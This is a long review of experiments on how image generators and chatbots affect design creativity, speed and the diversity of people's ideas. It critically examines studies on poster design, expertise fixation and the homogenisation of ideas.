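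Studies of real campaigns show that AI images can be more useful than human-made ones, but are not always. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) used data from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. It compared 4,633 advertisements, grouped by advertiser, campaign and day, with both AI-generated and human-made images in each group. Across all advertisements, those with AI images had a higher click-through rate (0.76% against 0.65%), but within the groups there was no significant difference. AI images did better than human-made ones only when they did not look like AI, and strong colour was one of the features that made people suspect AI. The bright colours that the lab's members liked might therefore make an advertisement look AI-generated and remove that advantage. The AI images came from Stable Diffusion 2, a model even older than DALL-E 3.

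People can also choose AI images for their likely usefulness. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura combined an image generator with software that predicted how well a picture would perform and whether it suited the brand. They tested the system on Instagram for an outdoor-activities company. According to *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the system's pictures had a click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.78% for pictures from an AI model tuned only for looks and 0.65% for a professional designer's. In a second test 18 months later, the system's lead over the company's own designs was much smaller, at 3.38% against 3.24%. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes other experiments in which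 advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those of human experts.

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, mostly inexperienced designers had 25 minutes and no information about which pictures people click on. The experiment tested only how such people do with a general-purpose chatbot, so AI-supported advertisements made under other conditions could be more useful.

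### Tests straight after each session

After each session, before the alternative uses and anagram tests, participants rated their mood (how relaxed, pleased and energetic they felt) and their self-efficacy, or belief in their own ability.

Across all 36 people, neither these ratings nor the test scores differed significantly between the two sessions. As far as such short tests can measure, 25 minutes with ChatGPT affected people's divergent and convergent thinking no differently than 25 minutes of ordinary design work.

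Fu and colleagues did find a difference among people who had never used AI tools for design. After the ChatGPT session they listed an average of 14.3 uses of 12.3 different kinds, compared with 12.5 uses of 10.2 kinds after the unaided session. People who already knew such tools showed no significant change. Fu and colleagues suggest that AI gives newcomers a boost that wears off with familiarity.

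About twelve people is a small sample for these conclusions, and the exact number is slightly uncertain. The text implies 12 newcomers, but the list of participants shows 14 who had never used AI for design. The averages fit 12, since 14 people cannot list an average of exactly 12.25 kinds of use.

The number of tests is a bigger problem. Fu and colleagues had eight measures, counting fluency, flexibility and originality separately. They examined these in the whole group, in people with and without AI experience, and in native and non-native English speakers, which makes about 40 comparisons. At the usual significance threshold, about two of the 40 would come out positive by chance even if AI had no effect. The two positive results among people without AI experience are also closely related, because a person who lists more uses will usually list more kinds of use. Fu and colleagues do not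 report a correction for the number of tests. They also mention a difference by native language but give no figures for it.

They also don't report a direct test of whether newcomers gained more than experienced users. The result can easily be significant in one group and not in the other even when both changed by similar amounts. Their explanation is that the boost wears off, but they compared different people on a single day, which cannot show how anyone changed over time.

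Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear. Most of the newcomers to AI were also new to design: 13 of the 14 listed rated their design experience as beginner or minimal, compared with five of the other 22. Nobody took the tests before the first session, so it is also unclear whether ChatGPT raised the newcomers' scores or unaided work lowered them. A beginner who has just spent 25 minutes struggling with Photoshop may be too tired to think of many uses for a bottle.

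## Novices and professionals making posters: better ideas, slower execution

Fu and colleagues' participants could use ChatGPT from the first idea to the finished advertisement, so the ratings do not show at which stage it helped. Most participants were also not expert designers. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, by Jinghui Hou, Lei Wang and colleagues, describes two experiments that address both problems. The researchers separated ideation from implementation. They first compared design students with other students, then repeated the experiment with working designers.

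### Two stages and four groups

In the student experiment, 192 people at a university known for graphic design each made a poster to promote a small rural county in southeast China. The researchers counted the 84 design students as experts and the other 108, who studied subjects such as communication and marketing, as novices. Everyone worked alone with the same photographs, news articles and example poster ideas.

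During ideation, the students brainstormed, considered styles and colours, and sketched concepts. During implementation, they refined the idea they preferred and submitted one finished poster. The researchers randomly assigned students to have AI for ideation only, implementation only, both stages or neither. The AI was Stable Diffusion V1.1, an early image generator, and students got a short tutorial before using it.

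Three design professionals, who did not know the purpose of the experiment, rated each person's work after each stage from 1 to 7 for novelty, relevance (how well the work suited its purpose and audience) and complexity. Novelty and relevance roughly match the two halves of the usual definition of creativity, but complexity concerns the look of the image, so a richly detailed picture can score well on it without containing a good idea. The researchers also timed both stages.

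The second experiment involved 120 working graphic and visual designers, with 30 in each group. They made an advertisement for a farm product from a low-income rural area, as an entry in a real competition. They worked on their own computers and used Midjourney V6.1, a much newer generator. No novices took part, so the direct comparison between novices and experts relies only on the students.

### Higher ratings after ideation

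Students who had AI for ideation scored 76% higher for novelty, 24% higher for relevance and 97% higher for complexity than those without it. The percentages are large partly because the scores without AI were close to the bottom of the scale. Average novelty across all 192 students was 1.74, which implies about 1.3 without AI and 2.2 with it. Design students and novices gained about equally. The professionals gained much more, about 2.7 points for novelty, 2.3 for relevance and 2.5 for complexity. Their newer generator may explain some of the difference, but the task and the participants also differed.

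The judges were comparing generated pictures with sketches that people had made in a few minutes. Part of the gain therefore probably reflects polish.

Hou and colleagues expected AI to save time in ideation, but ideation took longer with it. Students spent six more minutes, which Hou and colleagues call a slight increase, although the averages imply a rise from about six and a half minutes to 12. Professionals spent about 12 more minutes.

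Some of the differences among students may also be due to chance. During ideation, students who had AI for that stage only and students who had it for both stages were doing the same thing, yet the estimated gain in novelty was 1.32 points for the first group and 0.83 for the second. Hou and colleagues suggest that this may be random variation, or that students who expected to keep the AI made less use of it at first. The half-point gap is as large as some of the effects they found in implementation. Among the professionals, the two groups' gains were almost identical.

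### Slower work in implementation

Because a finished poster's score also reflects the idea it started from, Hou and colleagues isolated implementation by measuring how much each person's score rose between the two stages. The table compares people who had AI for implementation only with similar people who had no AI.

| Effect of AI in implementation only | Novices | Design students | Professionals |
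|---|---|---|---|
| Extra improvement in novelty | +0.62 | +0.24 (could be chance) | +0.60 (could be chance) |
| Extra improvement in relevance | +0.52 | +0.09 (could be chance) | +0.36 (could be chance) |
| Extra improvement in complexity | +1.01 | +0.21 (could be chance) | +0.52 (could be chance) |
| Extra minutes | +1 (could be chance) | +13 | +15 |

Novices' posters improved more with AI than without it, and the work took them about as long either way. Design students took 57% longer with AI and professionals took about 14.6 minutes longer, but neither group's posters improved significantly more.

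The slowdown is the firmer result because it appeared in both experiments. For the professionals, the plausible range is about 6 to 23 extra minutes.

The evidence that professionals gained nothing in creativity is weaker. Their estimated gain in novelty, 0.60, is almost the same as the novices' 0.62, but it is not statistically significant because the professionals' scores varied more. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 1.3.

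Hou and colleagues also tested directly whether AI helped novices more than design students. The difference in AI's effect was significant for complexity but not for novelty or relevance. The difference in time, about 12 minutes, was right at the usual significance threshold. Each group contained only about 20 design students, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate gain among them.

### Following an advertisement through both stages

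When a professional uses AI only for ideation, their work scores about 2.71 points higher for novelty after that stage than the work of a professional without AI. It then improves by 1.08 points less during implementation, so the finished advertisement is about 1.6 points ahead.

The −1.08 does not mean that the work got worse, as the approximate average scores for novelty make clear:

| Professionals' use of AI | After ideation | Change in implementation | Finished work |
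|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | +1.4 | 3.9 |
| Ideation only | 5.2 | +0.3 | 5.5 |
| Implementation only | 2.8 | +2.0 | 4.8 |
| Both stages | 5.1 | +0.3 | 5.5 |

Designers with AI already scored above 5 out of 7, so they had less room to improve than designers without AI, who started from a rough sketch. Designers without AI would do much of their catching up even if AI ideas were no harder to finish than other ideas.

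Professionals who had AI for both stages got the same results as those who had it only for ideation. Hou and colleagues therefore advise companies to use AI mainly for ideation and to let expert designers decide when and how much to use it in implementation.

By the same calculation, novices who had AI for ideation were about 1.3 points ahead of unaided novices on the finished poster, and design students who had it were about 0.6 points ahead of unaided design students. Unaided design students may have used their skills to close part of the gap during implementation, but the difference between 1.3 and 0.6 could also be due to chance.

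### Expertise fixation

Hou and colleagues attribute the slowdown to expertise fixation, which means sticking to well-practised methods even when another would work better. Psychologists also call this the Einstellung effect. It differs from design fixation, which means clinging to an example or an idea.

Abraham Luchins demonstrated the Einstellung effect in 1942 with puzzles about water jugs. Suppose someone has jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 litres and needs exactly 100 litres. They can fill the largest jug, pour off 21 litres, and then pour off 3 litres twice. After several puzzles with the same solution, they get jugs of 28, 76 and 3 litres and need 25. They only have to fill the first jug and pour off 3 litres. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) recounts that many of Luchins' participants called such a puzzle insoluble.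 People who had not done the earlier puzzles solved it easily.

Chess players do something similar. In one experiment, experts found a familiar checkmate in five moves but missed a less familiar one in three moves. They said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar one. Experience can also hinder people at work. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* describes experiments in which new tax rules interfered with the reasoning of experienced tax practitioners, while students learned the rules quickly.

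A trained designer makes a poster in a practised order, starting with a hand sketch, then adding colour and shading, cleaning up the lines and settling the final layout. An image generator turns a written request straight into a finished picture. According to Hou and colleagues, experts lose time because they try to fit the picture into their own method or redo large parts of it. Novices have no established method, so they are more open to working the way the generator does.

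### What the revision counts show

People are often unaware of expertise fixation, so Hou and colleagues measured it from the screen recordings rather than with a questionnaire. They counted how many elements each designer added to the poster or edited during implementation. Design students who had AI only in that stage made 17.5 revisions on average, compared with 12.2 for those with no AI. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The professionals made 16.3 revisions with AI and 13.0 without it, a gap that would arise by chance 2% of the time.

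The experts reworked more, but the reason is unclear from the counts. These design students made 44% more revisions in 57% more time, so the higher count may largely reflect the longer time they worked. A designer would also revise more if they were stuck in a habit, had high standards, or used software that kept adding things nobody had asked for.

The comparison with chess is also imperfect. A player who misses a checkmate in three moves and takes one in five has made a mistake, but nobody showed that finishing a poster with the image generator was better than finishing it by hand. Experts without AI worked faster than those with it, and their work improved by a similar amount, so any experts who preferred their own methods may have been right.

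Greater expertise does not necessarily make people more prone to the effect either. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) found that it affected even strong chess players, but less so the stronger they were. Sheridan and Reingold gave 17 experts and 17 novices a position with a good familiar move and a better unfamiliar one. Eight people in each group chose the familiar move. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert avoided it.

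### Rival explanations

Hou and colleagues tested whether too many options had overwhelmed their participants. With AI, people tried more ideas during ideation but still took only about one into implementation, and the professionals reported no more difficulty choosing. This makes overload in ideation unlikely. But the professionals who slowed down most got AI only at implementation, so the test does not cover the options they faced then.

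Professionals who used AI in implementation reported that the work clearly departed from their normal routine, while those who used it only in ideation did not. This fits expertise fixation, but people would give the same answers about any unfamiliar tool, including a badly designed one.

Poor control over the tool is a strong alternative explanation for the slower execution. A professional finishing a poster may want to move one tree, lighten one corner or change the shape of one letter. *GenTune* (2025) examined how designers who create scenes for films and games refine AI-generated images. The designers often could not tell which words in a prompt controlled which part of the image, so they worked by trial and error. The images also included things the prompt had not mentioned, and they lacked editable layers that would have made corrections easier. One designer said of such repairs, "I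 would rather start over".

A novice who is happy with a picture much better than anything they could draw may never run into these problems. In InnovationMap's *Houston researcher examines how AI helps and hurts creativity*, Hou says, "For designers, it can become burdensome to revise what AI made." This explanation fits both poor control and habit.

Professionals who had AI in both stages took only about 6.5 minutes longer in implementation than those without AI, a difference that could be chance. This is some evidence against the idea that AI slows experts by clashing with their habits in implementation, since that clash should slow them whether or not they also used AI for ideation. But these professionals did report a significant departure from their routine. Design students with AI in both stages were about 2.5 minutes slower than those without it, compared with 13 minutes for those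 who had AI in implementation only.

Experts were clearly slower only when they first used the generator halfway through the job. People who had used it for ideation had already practised with it and were refining a picture it had made. Those who started without it had to turn their own sketch into a prompt without knowing whether the output would match it. Lack of practice and poor control therefore explain the results at least as well as habit does.

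Newer image generators are better at changing one part of a picture and leaving the rest alone. The slowdown should shrink with these tools if poor control caused it, but if the cause was habit, it should remain until designers change how they work. Hou and colleagues got similar results with Stable Diffusion V1.1 and Midjourney V6.1, but both tools mainly produced whole pictures from written prompts, so the comparison does not show which explanation is right.

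### Experts who worked faster with AI

Experts do not always work more slowly with AI. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, had 219 professional and student artists illustrate two passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Most made the first picture without AI and could use an image generator for the second, while a randomly chosen control group made both without it. Access to AI shortened the work by 24 minutes on average. Quality rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance.

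The researchers also had experts rate snapshots of the work taken every 15 minutes. Artists using AI reached an average score of 53 out of 100 in the first 15 minutes, which took them an hour without it. After about an hour, further work with AI brought almost no improvement. About 77% of the artists finished sooner with AI than without it. For 36%, the final picture was worse than their earlier one, and most of these artists had also worked for less time.

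The artists could choose whether to use the generator, when to use it and when to stop. In Hou and colleagues' study, the slowest experts got a generator only after they had settled on an idea without it. The contrast suggests that much depends on when people get the AI and who decides how to use it.

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of tools that turn written requests into designs. Product managers, who plan products but do not usually design them, saved time on the simpler tasks. Product designers saved time only on the most complex task, and their overall saving was not significant.

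AI may also reduce the value of some skills without making expertise irrelevant. In Chen and colleagues' control group, artists who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.43. Among those who used AI, the correlation was only 0.13, probably because drawing technique mattered less once the software did much of the drawing.

Skill at seeing and describing pictures still seems to help. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) gave the same image generator to 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople with similar education. Each person wrote short prompts to copy four pictures as closely as possible, then to make images as different as possible from four others. On a software-scored similarity scale where 1 means identical, the artists' copies were 0.03 closer to the originals than the laypeople's, and their new images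 were 0.02 further away. These advantages were small but remained after the researchers adjusted for experience with AI.

Together, these experiments suggest that AI reduces the gap between novices and experts most when the task is to produce a good-looking picture quickly. Experts keep some advantage in deciding what to ask for, but they can lose time when they need exact changes to the image.

### Why the avatar experiment found the opposite

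Hou and colleagues report that AI reduced fixation when people were generating ideas, but in the avatar experiment an image generator increased it. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted how many features people copied from the example robot and measured how widely their sketches ranged across kinds of avatar. Hou and colleagues had judges rate the novelty of each person's work. They could not score the range of sketches because most participants kept only one idea at the end of ideation. Their participants had also seen example poster ideas, but the researchers did not measure how much they copied from them. Hou and colleagues' evidence for reduced fixation is the higher ratings and the larger number of ideas that people tried.

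A designer could copy the composition of an example poster, fill it with striking mountains from an image generator, and score high for novelty. The copied composition would count against the same designer in the avatar experiment, and both results could be correct.

The time allowed also matters. Avatar participants had a fixed 20 minutes, so prompting took time away from drawing, whereas Hou and colleagues' students spent anywhere from 1 to 50 minutes on ideation. Students with AI tried about 50% more ideas than those without it but took about 80% longer. Professionals with AI tried twice as many ideas in nearly twice the time. AI therefore did not clearly increase the number of ideas per minute in either experiment.

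Lin and Xie (2026), in *Stimulating or constraining creativity?*, tested AI under conditions more like those of the avatar experiment. In three 10-minute sessions, 41 product design students sketched as many ideas for a chair as they could, one without help, one with image search and one with Doubao, a Chinese AI assistant that generates images. They averaged about 3.0 ideas unaided, 2.9 with image search and 2.2 with AI.

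Three experts also rated the work without knowing which method each student had used. They scored AI-assisted sketches lower for variety than sketches made with image search or unaided. AI-assisted sketches also scored lower for originality than those made with image search, but did not differ significantly from unaided ones. The students still rated AI as the easiest to use, and as better for exploring ideas than working unaided.

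The difference between counting and judging does not fully explain why the results differ. Lin and Xie's experts judged originality, as Hou and colleagues' did, but found no gain from AI. Lin and Xie's students sketched chairs by hand under a time limit, whereas the poster makers could spend extra time on a single image. The criteria also matter. In *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation* (Lin, 2026), 32 design students worked on the same brief with and without AI. Experts rated the AI-assisted ideas higher for how they framed the problem, but the unaided ideas higher for innovation.

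The poster experiments are more relevant to a designer who needs one attractive concept and has time to develop it, and the avatar and chair experiments to a team that wants many different possibilities in a short session.

Neither poster experiment measured how similar the designers' work was, so the higher ratings do not rule out homogenisation.

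## Short stories and toy ideas: individual gains and growing similarity

To detect homogenisation, researchers have to compare different people's work. Most have used stories and short written ideas, because software can compare texts easily.

### How alike are two ideas?

To measure how similar a group's texts are, researchers use software to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar lists. The researchers then compare every pair of texts within a group and average the similarity scores. If the average is higher for people who used AI than for people who didn't, the AI-assisted texts are more alike.

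Each list can be pictured as an arrow. People usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The calculation multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the length of each arrow.

Suppose six designers each propose one improvement to the ticket machine, three of them with a chatbot. Each idea's embedding here has two numbers, one for how much the idea concerns the screen and one for how much it concerns human help. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning.

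| Designer | Idea | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A, no AI | Larger text on the screen | (5, 0) |
| B, no AI | A video call to a clerk | (3, 4) |
| C, no AI | A clerk who visits on market days | (0, 5) |
| D, with AI | A screen that reads each step aloud | (5, 0) |
| E, with AI | A cartoon clerk on the screen | (4, 3) |
| F, with AI | A cartoon clerk who tells jokes | (4, 3) |

Every arrow has a length of 5, so each sum is divided by 5 × 5 = 25. For A and B, the sum is 5 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 15, so the similarity is 0.6. B and C score 0.8, and A and C score 0, so the average without AI is 0.47. With AI, D scores 0.8 with both E and F, and E and F score 1 with each other, so the average is 0.87. Some researchers report diversity instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.53 without AI and 0.13 with it.

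In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) illustrate the method with real product ideas. An adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser are close together because both are stands that make reading more comfortable. A strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack is far from both.

Researchers can also calculate the group's score by comparing each text with the average of all the others, or by connecting all the ideas in a network with the shortest possible total line length and averaging the length of the lines. Terwiesch and colleagues used all three methods on data from four studies, including their own. Ideas made wholly or partly by AI were less diverse than ideas from people in all 16 comparisons, whichever method they used.

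The scores depend on the software that makes the embeddings, so they are comparable only within a study. Embeddings may reflect writing style as well as content, and a chatbot's style is fairly uniform.

### Eight-sentence stories

Much of the later research starts from an experiment on fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the United Kingdom, not chosen for their writing skill, to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. The story had to be about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet.

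The researchers randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group wrote without AI. The second could click a button to get a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and the third could get up to five such ideas. Writers could not copy and paste the ideas or type their own requests. Another 600 people then read six stories each, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI, and rated them on nine-point scales. They judged usefulness by whether a story suited its audience and whether a publisher might develop it into a book.

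Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those by writers without AI. Based on these percentages, unaided stories averaged about 3.8 for novelty and 5.0 for usefulness, so the gains were about a third of a point and half a point. Access to one idea gave smaller gains. Writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ between groups.

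Before writing, participants took a quick test of divergent thinking in which they named ten words as different from one another as possible. Those who did worst on the test gained the most from AI. With five AI ideas available, their stories scored 10.7% higher for novelty, and their scores caught up with those of the people who did best on the test, who gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of all the others in its group, on a similarity scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories, which does not mean that the stories were 10% more alike. Nobody tested whether a reader would notice the change.

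Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5% closer in meaning to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were. This suggests that the writers stayed close to the ideas they were given, much as people in the avatar experiment copied the pictures on their screens.

The experiment may overstate the effect, because every idea on a given topic came from the same short request. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the AI took on ten different characters and produced 300 plots. Stories by people with access to these plots were as diverse as stories by people without AI, and there was some evidence that access to a single plot made stories more diverse. Some of the similarity in the original experiment therefore probably came from repeating the same request, not from the model alone.

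### A fan and a brick

In experiments that Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung published in 2024, participants thought of gifts, found new uses for household items and invented toys from everyday objects. Each person submitted one idea. Those told to use ChatGPT wrote their own requests, as chatbot users normally do, and outside raters found their ideas more creative than those of people who searched the web or had no help. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same main results, which confirms the calculations but does not test the effect on new people. The gains ranged from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations.

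Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, of the Wharton business school, then used the same data in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025). They accept that ChatGPT made individual ideas more creative, but show that it made the pool of ideas less diverse.

In one example, nine people using ChatGPT independently gave a toy made from a fan and a brick the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, a notice from the research centre that Terwiesch co-directs. Only 6% of the ideas from people with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people without it.

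Ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of the 45 comparisons the researchers made across five experiments. Many of the comparisons use the same data, so they are weaker evidence than 45 separate experiments would be. One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, the researchers attribute this to a task so constrained that nobody's ideas could vary much.

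According to Terwiesch and colleagues' summary, Lee and Chung replied that their tasks concerned everyday problems and measured the creativity of individuals, not the range of a group's ideas. This limits what can be concluded about companies from the reanalysis, but it does not explain why the ideas became more alike. It does show that the harm from similar ideas depends on their purpose, since someone choosing a present for a friend loses nothing if a stranger thinks of the same one.

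People tended to send ChatGPT similar requests and get similar answers. Using it in separate conversations made the answers even more alike. In one test by Terwiesch and colleagues, a model's product ideas were much less diverse when it produced each one in a separate session than when it listed many in one session. Within a session, the model can avoid repeating earlier ideas because they remain in the conversation, but it has no record of the ideas it gave other users.

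Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, gave 36 people idea-generation tasks that included product design. When people used ChatGPT, their ideas were more like other people's, but each person's own ideas were no more alike. This may be why homogenisation is hard for an individual to notice, since a designer could get a varied list from a chatbot without realising that a colleague has much the same one.

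### When AI ideas made a group more diverse

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in a large experiment, reported in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. They collected 3,414 ideas from 844 volunteers, many recruited through a newsletter for creative professionals. In a version of the Alternative Uses Test, participants ranked the creativity of six example uses for an object such as a tyre or a shoe, then wrote one use of their own.

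In the control condition, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many of them came from ChatGPT, either labeled as such or unlabeled. Each participant completed up to five rounds, each with a different object and condition. Each new idea became an example for the next few people, in chains of 20. The chains imitate a brainstorming meeting, where people build on one another's ideas.

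Ideas that people wrote after seeing many AI examples were more diverse than ideas from the control condition. A diversity value taken at random from the many-examples condition would exceed one from the control condition about 65% of the time when the examples were labeled as AI and 63% of the time when they were not (effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.26, where 0 means no difference and 1 means always higher). Seeing a few AI examples made little or no difference. Creativity scores, which came from software trained to imitate human ratings, did not differ between the conditions.

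The control condition helps explain the result. Without AI examples, ideas grew more alike as the chain went on, with diversity falling by 0.39 points per participant on a 100-point scale, or about seven points over a chain of 20. In chains with many AI examples, diversity stayed roughly level. People were converging on one another's ideas, and ChatGPT's examples interrupted this because they came from outside the chain.

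The two experiments do not really contradict each other. Doshi and Hauser compared people who could get AI ideas with people who worked alone. Ashkinaze and colleagues, whose participants did not use a chatbot themselves, compared a mixture of human and AI examples with human examples only. A team may widen its range of ideas by displaying a few dozen chatbot ideas next to its own, but is likely to narrow it if everyone privately asks the same chatbot.

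### Nineteen studies pooled

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined the research in a meta-analysis. They searched for studies from 2022 to early 2026 that compared people working with generative AI with people working without it, and found 19 studies in 18 articles. These yielded 61 effect sizes, since one study can compare several groups or use several measures. Results from the same study tend to resemble one another, so the researchers used a three-level model, which avoids treating them as 61 independent findings.

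The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that AI-assisted work was more homogeneous overall by d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores for AI-assisted and unaided work follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen AI-assisted score will be higher than a randomly chosen unaided one about 59% of the time. With no effect, it would be 50%.

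This effect is small but seems reliable. It held when the researchers varied their analysis, and they found no sign that it resulted from journals preferring positive results. But its size is still uncertain. The earlier meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues put the loss of diversity at 0.86, which would be 73% by the same calculation. Some of the gap may arise because Holzner and colleagues included only between-subjects experiments.

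The effect was stronger when answers had to address a specific problem, such as improving public transport (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*), and weaker for open exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. A possible reason is that people rely more on the chatbot's predictable suggestions when the problem is specific. This seems to conflict with the fan-and-brick researchers' explanation of their one exception, but both explanations can be right. Homogenisation should be greatest when a problem is narrow enough that a chatbot tends to give the same answer, but open enough that people can find many.

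Design problems are often of this kind, but little of the meta-analysis is about design. De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the tasks into divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. Idea generation resembles the ideation stage of design, so the stronger effect there is relevant to designers. But most of the studies used text tools, so the pooled figure is weak evidence about sketches, layouts or finished products.

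In the avatar experiment, participants who used Midjourney sketched the same kinds of avatar as other people only slightly more often than unaided participants did, which is consistent with the small pooled effect.

A few of the pooled studies compared essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became widespread, and also found a small loss of diversity. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because other things changed over the same period, but it suggests that the effect also occurs outside laboratories. There are tentative signs that the loss persists when people go on to work without AI.

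### Does each person gain while the group loses?

Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. A writer who uses AI gets better ratings, so more writers start using it. Each new story is slightly more similar to the others, and readers end up with a narrower range. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, which they co-wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the same pattern in caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

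*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) also cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which essays written by people contributed about two to eight times as much to the diversity of the collection as essays written by GPT-4.

The argument assumes that the individual gains will last once everyone uses AI. Doshi and Hauser's readers saw only six stories each, and a third of the writers in the study had no AI. A reader who had already seen 50 stories based on similar GPT-4 ideas might find the next one less novel. The advantage of using AI would then shrink, and some writers would have a reason to do without it. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether this happens.

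It also assumes that the lost variety was worth having. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this with ideas for products that college students might buy for $50 or less. They took 200 ideas that students on a business course had produced in 2021, before chatbots were common, and had GPT-4 generate another 200. For half of the GPT-4 ideas, the prompt included six successful ideas from earlier courses. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product.

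| Source of ideas | Average purchase probability | Ideas among the best 40 | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.4% | 5 of 200 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 46.4% | 15 of 100 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, six examples | 49.3% | 20 of 100 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 produced 35 of the best 40 ideas, even though its ideas were much more alike. To check whether the similarity came only from style, the researchers had an AI model rewrite all 400 ideas. Between 80% and 90% of the difference in similarity remained, so most of it came from the content.

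The students proposed products that GPT-4 did not, but people mostly did not want them. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less likely people were to buy the product. Students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and purchase probability.

For a company that wants one product to sell next year, this is a good argument against worrying about diversity. It is weaker for a company that wants something really new, since people asked about an unfamiliar product may not yet know they would want it. It also does not account for several competing companies consulting the same model and all making the same product, such as a laptop riser. The comparison was between students and GPT-4 working separately, so it does not show what the students would have produced with GPT-4's help.

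### Lost or reorganised?

De Rooij and Biskjaer interpret their results as a reorganisation of creative diversity rather than a loss of creativity, with AI changing where variety occurs and where it is constrained. They add that the effect may be slight in any one piece of work but matter a great deal when millions of people use similar systems.

*A Theory of Information, Variation* (Ghafouri, 2025) offers a more detailed version of this idea, in which AI first makes the work within each specialised field more uniform. Variety can then recover as people combine ideas from different fields, but only if they select and rework what the AI produces instead of deferring to it. In design, this might mean combining a standard ticket machine with a standard hotel reception desk to make something unlike either.

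The pooled studies cannot confirm this theory. They found that different people's work became more alike, but their measures would not detect variety that grew elsewhere, such as between fields or in the later development of ideas. The reply is right that a fall in diversity between people doesn't prove that people have become less creative. But the reply does not show that anything has made up for the fall.

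There is better evidence that how people use AI affects how much variety remains. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) examines how diversity changes as more of a population adopts the same AI agent. More diversity remained when people and AI worked together in smaller steps, and when the agents behaved in more varied ways.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes an experiment in which native and non-native speakers wrote metaphors in English. They worked without AI, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI that refined their own ideas. Without AI, the non-native speakers contributed more diversity than the native speakers. When the AI supplied the ideas, everyone's metaphors became more alike and the researchers could no longer detect this difference. When the AI only refined people's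 ideas, both the overall diversity and the non-native speakers' larger contribution remained.

But the AI's ideas also raised individual writers' ratings, so they had a reason to use AI in the way that was worse for the group. The exception was non-native speakers who worked in their own language at the ideas stage, where both individual ratings and the group's diversity improved.

This result complicates Hou and colleagues' advice that companies should use AI mainly for ideation. The poster makers gained most at that stage, but if AI ideas narrow the range of posters as they narrowed the range of metaphors, a company with many designers could also lose the most variety there. However, metaphors are very different from posters, and nobody has run the same comparison with designers.

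Companies that want to use AI for ideation can vary their prompts. Terwiesch and colleagues got more diverse product ideas from GPT-4o, a later model, by giving it a different character for each session, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Adding practical constraints also helped, such as requiring the product to fold flat to fit in an envelope. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet had much less effect, so the variation has to be relevant to the problem. Combining ideas from several companies' models made them about as diverse as the students' ideas.

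In one of their most successful methods, they gave the model 100 student ideas and asked it to keep the problem each student had identified but find a different solution. Designers already collect such problems in user research. But if they use the same chatbot to decide what users need, the problems may become more alike as well.

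## Fifteen models and the same design briefs: how alike their designs are

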